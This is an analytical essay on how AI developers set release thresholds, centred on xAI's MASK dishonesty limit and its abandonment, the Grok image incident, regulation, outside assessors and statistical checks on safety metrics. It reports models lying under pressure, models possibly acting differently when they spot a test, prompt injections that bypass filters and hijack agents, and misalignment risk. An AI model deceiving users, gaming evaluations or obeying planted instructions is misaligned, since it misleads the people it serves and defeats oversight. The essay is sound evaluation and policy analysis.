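Companies began to write down rules for releasing AI systems in September 2023, when Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. No law specified which tests to use or what scores to require, so each company decided for itself.

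### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was one of the sixteen. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). On August 20, xAI (2025) published a risk management framework with two numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK had to be less than 1 in 2. The MASK limit was the only number that xAI attached to "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down. xAI reasoned that a tendency to deceive could make this more likely.

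Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, set out to separate honesty from knowledge. A model that gives a wrong date because it has the date wrong is inaccurate, but it is not lying. A lie has to contradict the answer that the model gives when nothing pushes it to say something else. The test works like this:

1. The tester gives the model a reason to say something false. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.
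2. The tester asks the model for the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that its belief is consistent.
3. Another language model reduces each reply to a plain answer, and a program compares the answers.

The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. Evasive replies do not count as lies, so a model that evaded every question would get the best possible score, zero. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic results 86.4% of the time.

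The limit was easy to meet. Ren and colleagues had published rates for ten leading models, and eight were already below 50%. The rates ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for xAI's older Grok 2. Grok 4, whose safety report xAI dated the same day as the limit, scored 43%. A limit may still be reasonable if the developer's current product already meets it, but xAI gave no reason for choosing 50%.

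Critics thought 50% far too lenient, but most of their objections would apply to any limit on MASK. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model puts an instruction ahead of the truth. This matters to a customer who asks a shop's chatbot about a product, but it reveals little about whether a model would pursue aims of its own. A model with such aims would have good reason to answer honestly whenever it suspected a test, and the mammoth question looks very much like one. xAI acknowledges in its framework that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. A low score on MASK is therefore weak evidence that people can control a model. A high score may exaggerate how deceptive a model is, because a model that plays the zoo employee may just be acting the part it was given.

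### What happened to the limit

Six days after xAI published the limit, the company's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI had released the model anyway, and the card did not mention the limit. xAI said the result raised no serious concerns for the time being because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the framework made no exception for coding models, and the card acknowledged that people could use this one for general chat. Coding models also run commands and change files, so loss of control seems at least as relevant to them as to a chatbot.

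Later models scored as follows:

| Model | Safety report | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Original |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47%, or 63% with reasoning off | Original |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49%, or 46% with reasoning off | Original |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified |
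| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | Regraded |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | Regraded |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's model catalogue page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. The model exceeded the limit with reasoning off, although xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) presents the ability to skip reasoning as a feature.

Grok 4.1 passed by about ten questions in a thousand. With a thousand questions, chance can move a score by about three percentage points either way, so another set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the 50% limit. xAI had set no limit on how often a model could give in to users' misleading suggestions, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that this rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for Grok 4.1.

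The framework did not specify whether its limit of 1 in 20 for biology and chemistry questions applied with or without prompt injections, text meant to get around the safeguards. Grok 4.1's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, but 20% when the tester added a prompt injection. The model may have refused some of the questions that got past the filter, so it may have answered fewer than 20%.

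The same card corrects an earlier mistake. xAI had meant to test refusals in six languages, but its previous cards reported results for English prompts only. xAI deserves credit for disclosing this, but the error appeared in more than one safety report before anyone caught it, and nobody outside the company could have found it without the test set.

xAI (2025) updated its framework in December and kept both limits. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then reported an improved MASK score, but two other results were much worse than Grok 4.1's. Working as an agent, the new model complied with 30% of explicitly malicious tasks, up from 14%. Attempts to hijack it with planted instructions succeeded 33% of the time, up from 5%. Neither test had a limit, so a model could get worse at both and still satisfy xAI's rule.

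The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June has no numerical limits and does not mention MASK. The decision to release a model now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In July, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduced a way of grading MASK that no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The card describes the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

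The new grading addresses one of the critics' objections and may well have made the test more valid. But the fall from 27% to 0.67% does not show that Grok became forty times more honest, because xAI did not publish a score for the same model under both methods. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives scores for two models under the new grading, and the newer model lied almost three times as often as the older one, though still rarely.

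Careful judgement of many results may be better than a threshold on one number that measures the wrong thing, but it is harder for outsiders to check. In August 2025 anyone could compare the 71.9% score with the 50% threshold and see that xAI had broken its own rule. No published score could show that under the June 2026 framework.

### The images the limits did not cover

On December 29, 2025, Musk's social network X introduced a feature that let users have Grok alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes. Grok produced 4.6 million images over the next 11 days. From a random sample of 20,000, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively estimated that Grok produced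 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

The estimate for children implies that the sample contained about 100 such images. If the group classified the images correctly, the true number could still be between about 19,000 and 28,000 because of sampling error alone.

A perfect MASK score would not have been evidence against this harm, because a model can undress someone in a photograph without asserting anything false. The framework's rules on malicious use focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. xAI had a more relevant test, which checked whether its models refused criminal requests. In the report on Grok Code Fast 1, the list of forbidden requests begins with child sexual abuse material, and the model complied with almost none of the requests. But the list does not include sexualized images of adults made without their consent,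 which were about 99% of the estimated total. xAI's report on Grok 4.1, published six weeks before the feature appeared, did not include any test of photo editing either.

xAI's frameworks also relied on the company watching what Grok did in public on X and responding rapidly. It repeated this assurance in the version dated December 30, the day after the feature appeared. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on January 14, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. This was 16 days after launch.

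Nobody had offered the MASK score as evidence about such images, so no reassuring metric for this harm preceded the disaster. The fault lay in xAI's earlier decision about which harms would have a limit.

Regulators had other powers. Ofcom (2026), Britain's media regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one on January 26, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed a new rule or better enforcement of the ones it had. A ban at least avoids having to choose an acceptable rate.

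### What company frameworks commit to

xAI's framework was unusual in having numerical limits at all. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

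All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and the others below 10%. A risk tolerance needs both a severity and a probability, as in aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm the company would accept, so nobody can work out how good a test score has to be.

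Some companies judge a model's risk by comparing it with their competitors' models. xAI argued that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks because it was no better at hacking than the best existing models. This is reasonable for a single release, since a criminal could use another company's model. But if every company argues this way, each release can make the next one look acceptable.

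The grades apply to companies' documents, not their conduct, so a company that promised little but tested carefully could get a low grade. They also depend on the graders' judgement, and SaferAI, which did the study, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues report that no company set a measurable threshold for its safeguards, but xAI's limit of 1 in 20 seems to be one.

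### Four answers

Companies that write their own thresholds act on the view that developers should choose the metrics. The best argument for this is that developers know the most about their models. xAI points out that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to foresee them all, and that most use is private, so outsiders see few of the failures. A developer can test a model before anyone else sees it and can add a new test within weeks, as OpenAI did after an update made its model flatter users. The main objection is that the same company profits from the release. It can excuse a missed limit, as xAI did within a week, or drop the limit.

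Others, including Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), want governments to set risk thresholds. The public bears the risk, and it can vote out a government but not a company's board. The usual objections are that officials know less than companies and that rules go out of date. A 2025 law requiring the original MASK test, for example, would now require a grading method that xAI has replaced for good reason. The FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times lasted half a century without good evidence to support it.

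A third proposal lets outside assessors choose the metrics. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, suggest that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would design the tests. The regulators could pay for expertise that governments lack, and would compete to find better methods. But they could also compete by being lenient, because developers would choose and pay them. Many people blame a similar arrangement for the generous ratings that credit agencies gave to bad mortgage debt before 2008. To address this, Hadfield and Clark would have governments oversee the private regulators, which again requires officials who can recognize a bad test.

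Under the fourth arrangement, developers propose the metric and the evidence, and someone else must approve them before release. Bengio and colleagues favour this too, to show that a system stays within the government's threshold. The arrangement uses the developer's knowledge but puts the burden of proof on the developer. Its weakness is that a reviewer may see only what the developer provides. Aviation's delegated certification worked roughly this way, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX based on an outdated analysis.

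| Who chooses | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Weak | Strongest | Fastest | Complete |
| Governments | Strong, unless the industry has too much influence | Often thin | Slow to change a rule | Whatever the law lets them demand |
| Outside assessors | Depends on who appoints and pays them | Strong, but there are few of them | Fairly fast | Whatever the contract allows |
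| Developers, with approval by others | Strong if the reviewer can refuse | Combines both sides' knowledge | Delays each release | Incomplete unless the reviewer can demand more |

Approval by others works best overall, provided that the reviewer can refuse approval and demand data. Even the independent study of Waymo's crashes relied on the company for mileage data. The case for letting developers choose is much stronger for metrics than for thresholds. Knowing how Grok works helps someone design a test of how often it lies, but it doesn't help them decide what rate is acceptable, because that depends on how much risk other people should bear for the sake of the product.

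A government could set the acceptable level of harm, let developers propose ways of measuring it, and have an independent body approve them. This could work soon for harms that happen often enough to count, such as sexualized images of real people or dangerous replies about self-harm. It is much harder for catastrophes, because nobody can yet convert a benchmark score into a yearly probability of losing control of an AI system. A legal limit on that probability would therefore depend largely on the reviewers' judgement, which technical checks on a metric can inform but not replace.

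### What the law requires

By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed laws on how developers manage the risks of their most advanced models. These laws mostly leave the metrics and thresholds to the developers. British law on self-driving vehicles is different:

| Law | Who picks the metric | Who picks the threshold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer, for kinds of risk that the code names | The developer, which must justify it | The EU's AI Office, and in many cases outside evaluators |
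| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | The developer | The state, which can seek fines, and anyone who reads the published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer | The state |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The developer | The developer | The state, and independent auditors every year from 2028 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government, through a statement of safety principles | Parliament, in words rather than numbers | The government, before and after it authorizes a vehicle |

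Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. xAI's June 2026 framework takes its four main areas of risk from the code: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also refers to risk tiers and safety margins but does not define them, so the public cannot tell what result would stop a release, though the AI Office may know more.

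California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law sets no acceptable probability for such harm. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear.

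This gives developers a reason to avoid numerical limits. If the law had been in force in August 2025 and had covered Grok Code Fast 1, a violation would have been easy to prove, because the model scored 71.9% against a limit of 50%. Proving that a company had failed to exercise "overall judgment" would be much harder. xAI removed its numerical limits six months after the law took effect, though nothing shows that the law was the reason. A state that wants clear thresholds may have to require them as well as punish companies that break them.

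New York's law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own framework would notice a broken limit, but could miss a harm the company had never set a limit for, as with Grok's images.

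British law requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than the baselines Cruise and Waymo used, which included drunk, tired and reckless drivers. But no database records how often careful and competent drivers crash, so the government still has to define the phrase in measurable terms. It planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

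### Assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside assessors access by agreement, before any state's audits begin. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six employees of METR, the nonprofit evaluation group, had access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

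A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. A delay matters most if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime, because the report can then no longer influence that decision.

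METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, shows what outside review can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

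METR thus accepted the conclusion but little of the argument for it. This matters because a model's lack of ability is a temporary reason to think it safe. If the next model is much more capable, the same safeguards and test results will support a weaker conclusion.

The review also shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and after seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review cannot see these examples, so they have to trust METR on this point.

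These arrangements give assessors much better access than the IIHS had to Waymo, and more freedom to publish than a consultant usually gets. But the announced terms only let assessors inspect and report; they don't let them stop a release. The companies could also decline to renew the arrangements, which may make assessors hesitate to publish freely, though METR's review was not timid.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

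On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

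A language model reads a text one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece, or token, which is often a word or part of one. If the *N* tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/256, and its fourth root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

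Models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable, because predicting a text well often requires knowledge of its subject. Following a proof, for example, helps a model predict its last line. Perplexity also takes little compute to measure, and it doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do.

Perplexity measures capability, not safety. A model that predicts chemistry papers well may help a student or a poisoner, and its perplexity does not show which requests it will refuse. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one had thorough safety training and the other had none. OpenAI's proposal therefore uses perplexity only to decide when a company must demonstrate its safeguards. Companies would still need a way to judge whether those safeguards were adequate, which is the harder problem and the one xAI's limits were meant to solve.

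Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at writing software without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning because those gains would not count towards the limit, which would be a case of Goodhart's law.

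Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game. Even honest companies would need to agree on many details. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, the first has a perplexity of 2⁵, or 32, and the second has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16, although it predicted the passage no better. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token would fix this. The companies would also have to agree on a test text and keep it out of training data, because a model that has memorized a passage predicts it almost perfectly.

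An agreement like this would relieve some of the pressure to match a competitor's lower standards, since every company that joined would face the same limit. But the companies would still be setting that limit themselves, so the choice would not be independent.

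## 2020 to 2026: How to test a safety metric before relying on it

No matter who chooses a release metric, someone should test it before a release depends on it. Six checks can do this. The early ones need little more than the developer's documents, and the later ones need outside data or a sample of real use, so a reviewer who takes them in order can reject a bad metric before collecting that data.

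### Matching metrics to hazards

A hazard analysis is a systematic list of the ways a system could cause harm, which the developer makes before anyone uses the system. The reviewer writes beside each hazard the metric that would get worse if that harm became more likely, then lists the hazards with nothing beside them. For the delivery vans with sensors only at the front, the result might look like this:

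| Hazard | Metric |
|---|---|
| Van drives into a vehicle or person ahead | Collisions per million miles |
| Van reverses into a child | None, because the count relies on front sensors |
| Van drives on after hitting someone | None |
| Battery catches fire while charging | None |

The company can sometimes address an empty row without adding a metric. For example, it could make every van that hits someone stay stopped until a remote operator lets it move. But it should decide this deliberately, and an empty row makes the gap hard to overlook.

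Most developers of AI tests don't publish such a list. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 72 specified which risks they left out. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they divided the levels of severity. A benchmark that doesn't distinguish severity can cover every hazard on the list and still count an insult the same as a recipe for poison.

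A safety case gives the reviewer something more exact to match metrics to. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree. The top holds one claim, such as that the vans are safe enough to deliver parcels in a certain town by day. The next levels hold the narrower claims it depends on, such as that the vans stop for people behind them. The bottom holds the evidence, such as test-track results.

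UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to keep checking the safety case against what happens in use. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain how developers do this by attaching safety performance indicators to claims in the case. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, and a breach shows that the claim is false. The developer then has to find the cause and change the safety case, the system or how people use it.

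A claim can be false even when its indicator looks perfect. Suppose the claim is "the vans stop for people behind them" and the indicator is the number of times a van brakes late while reversing. If a van fails to detect a person, it doesn't brake at all, so the failure doesn't add to the count.

UL 4600 also distinguishes lagging indicators, which count past harm (such as collisions), from leading indicators, which are meant to warn of future harm (such as unexpected activations of a safety system). The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. It strongly recommends comparing the two kinds over time, since a leading indicator is useful only if it changes before the harm occurs.

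Denney and Pai get leading indicators by measuring each safeguard separately. In their example of an aircraft that steers itself while taxiing, several safeguards, including a backup controller and emergency braking, are meant to prevent a fault from causing a runway departure. One indicator is how often the camera-based steering fails to disengage when it should. If operators gradually relax the safeguards, runway departures may stay at zero for years, but these failures would show up much earlier.

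### Indicators that monitor other indicators

A set of indicators can itself be inadequate, so Ratiu and colleagues propose eight further indicators to monitor it:

| What happens | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs, but no lower-level indicator was in breach | The indicators gave no warning |
| A high-level claim fails, but no lower-level indicator was in breach | The developer needs more low-level indicators |
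| An indicator is in breach again before staff have analysed the last breach | Staff cannot keep up, and the developer must act at once |
| Investigators cannot find the cause of a breach | The system needs better diagnostics |
| Breaches continue, and the other data offer no explanation | The indicators may be the wrong ones |
| The same breach recurs after a repair | The repair did not work |
| High-level breaches still come as a surprise after a revision of the indicators | More surprises are likely |
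| Breaches continue after a restriction on use | The developer must tighten the restriction or ground the fleet |

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses again after the company corrected its software. The row about repairs describes this pattern. A developer that had committed to this list would have had to reopen the problem without waiting for a regulator to ask.

Ratiu and colleagues call their list a starting point and had not validated it in practice as of 2024. The indicator for unforeseen losses reacts only after a loss. A larger limit is that the coverage check can find missing metrics only for hazards that someone has already listed. A large safety case also contains too many claims for each to have an indicator, so the developer has to choose which claims to track and may choose badly.

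### How far a clean result should move belief

Once a hazard has a metric, the reviewer needs to know whether the test is large enough. The zero-failure bound gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead asks how much such a result should change the view of someone undecided between two failure rates.

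Call the unacceptable rate *p*ᵤ and the acceptable one *p*ₛ. If the true rate is *p*ᵤ, the chance that a model gets through *n* independent prompts without a harmful reply is (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ. If the true rate is *p*ₛ, the chance is (1 − *p*ₛ)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, the reviewer multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by the ratio Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

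Suppose the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable one. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, 458 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of (0.99/0.995)⁴⁵⁸, or about 0.1. A reviewer who began with even odds would then put the chance that the model is unacceptable at 9%. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result on all 520 lowers the ratio only to 0.77, and the same reviewer would go from 50% to 44%.

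The formula also works backwards. To reach a chosen ratio *τ*, a test needs this many clean prompts:

*n* = ln *τ* / ln[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]

A tenfold update at a harm rate of 0.1% therefore takes 4,602 prompts, and at 0.01% it takes 46,049.

Kaur derives *τ* from how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the reviewer starts with even odds, the release is justified only when the ratio is 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The reviewer can do this calculation before the test, which makes it harder for a developer to decide afterwards that the evidence was sufficient.

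The same reasoning shows that a single failure can be evidence of a lower harm rate. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would fail about five times on average, and one with a 0.5% rate about two or three times. A single failure therefore favors the lower rate by about seven to one. At the lower pair of rates, one failure in 520 weakly favors the higher rate. This reasoning applies to how often a model fails. One reproducible failure is enough to show that a model can produce a working recipe for a nerve agent at all, and no number of clean replies would rule that out.

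Showing that a new model has a lower harm rate than an old one takes even larger tests. Kaur calculates that a developer would need to test each model on about 3,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, this chance, called statistical power, is 23%.

### Independence and the choice of rates

Kaur's formula assumes that the trials are independent. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. At the 1% rate, that reduces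 a fourteenfold update to roughly a twofold one. Kaur describes the correction as a first approximation, but related prompts always make a clean result weaker evidence.

Reviewers also have to know what counts as one trial. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. If each of the four prompts had at least one harmful response, the total was between 4 and 20. The rate per response, which is the rate users would care about, was then between 0.24% and 1.2%.

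The developer chooses both rates, and that choice affects how strong a result looks. With an unacceptable rate of 0.1%, a tenfold update takes about 4,602 prompts if the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, but only about 2,560 if it is a tenth. The same clean result then looks stronger for the same model. Kaur's harm rates are also assumptions, because developers have published few estimates of how often their models fail.

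The calculation shows that a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot produce even a twofold update if the unacceptable rate of a harm is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms this rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

### An audit of HarmBench

A large test is of little use if nobody knows what its score measures. The audit *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* shows how a reviewer can check this using only published results. HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, combines five sets of test items into one safety score, and four of them seem to measure whether a model refuses harmful requests.

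Three of those four no longer distinguish between the models, because almost every model passes almost every item. Their average pass rates are between 92% and 94%. Such saturation is common in AI testing. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation.

The fourth set, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%, so the auditors could examine it item by item. They used the results of 81 models on 398 items. Two language models had graded each reply on a five-point scale, and the auditors counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

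They then used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, each model has one level of ability, *θ*, and each item has a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones:

chance of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

If HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse, one *θ* per model should be enough to describe the results, and a model with a higher *θ* should be more likely to pass each item. If one model is better at refusing direct requests and another is better at refusing requests inside a long story, one *θ* per model can't capture that difference.

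To test this, the auditors hid a fifth of the results, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They did this five times, hiding different results each time. The best version with one ability gave the true outcome a typical probability of about 72%, and a version with three abilities gave it about 77%. These percentages are converted from the audit's error scores. The gain is modest, but the three-ability version did better in all five rounds.

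The three abilities correspond to direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items stand out most, because whether a model recites a song depends mainly on whether it memorized the song in training, and much less on whether it recognizes a harmful request. When the auditors removed these items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but by a smaller margin, so the copyright items seem to explain much, but not all, of the poor fit.

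This matters for a release decision because about a quarter of the items concern copyright. Suppose one model passes all 100 copyright items and 60% of the others, while a second passes 40 copyright items and 80% of the others. Both score 70%, but the first complies with twice as many of the dangerous requests.

The auditors also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Among models with the same overall ability, results on 13 items differed by developer. When the auditors scored the three kinds of request separately, only one item did. Some apparent differences between companies may come from combining different kinds of request in one score, although the auditors caution that their method could also hide real differences.

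The audit is limited because many of the 81 models are closely related and the results depend on the two language models that graded the replies. HarmBench's original grading method might give a different pattern. Even a good fit would not have shown that the benchmark measures harm, because a test can consistently measure something that has little to do with harm. Checking this requires comparing the scores with what happens to people.

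### External validation: the Epic sepsis alert

In external validation, people other than the developer measure a system's performance on data the developer did not choose. A clear example comes from hospitals' efforts to detect sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage the organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis, and antibiotics and fluids work better when doctors give them early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

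The usual metric for such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Alerts on a random 18% of stays would have missed 82% of cases. About one alert in eight was correct. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the cases, who had not received antibiotics in time. This is probably the best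 measure of what it added to the doctors' judgement.

The two sides had measured different things. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so it had in effect built a model to predict when doctors would notice sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

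A later study shows how much this matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the AUROC three times, each time leaving out more of the late predictions:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
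| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, and the model had access to those orders. A high score after a doctor has ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis is likely to be correct, but it gives the doctor no new information. The last row is the relevant one for early warning, and it shows that the model did no better than chance. It is also a harsh test, since any model would do worse early in a stay, when less information is available.

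An Epic spokesperson defended the model, telling Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had studied it within different routines and published findings of better patient outcomes. Outcomes could improve even with a low AUROC, for instance if the alerts led staff to check patients more often. But such findings would be evidence about the whole routine and would not support the accuracy figure Epic had given for the model.

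The case shows that the metric failed, but not that it caused deaths. These studies did not estimate how many patients would have lived with a better alert, and doctors do not depend on the alert to recognize sepsis. Kamran and colleagues found some sign of treatment in 94% of the sepsis cases.

### Validation at more than one site

One hospital's result may not hold elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the original model, so Michigan's poor result was not an isolated case. But results varied greatly between hospitals. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

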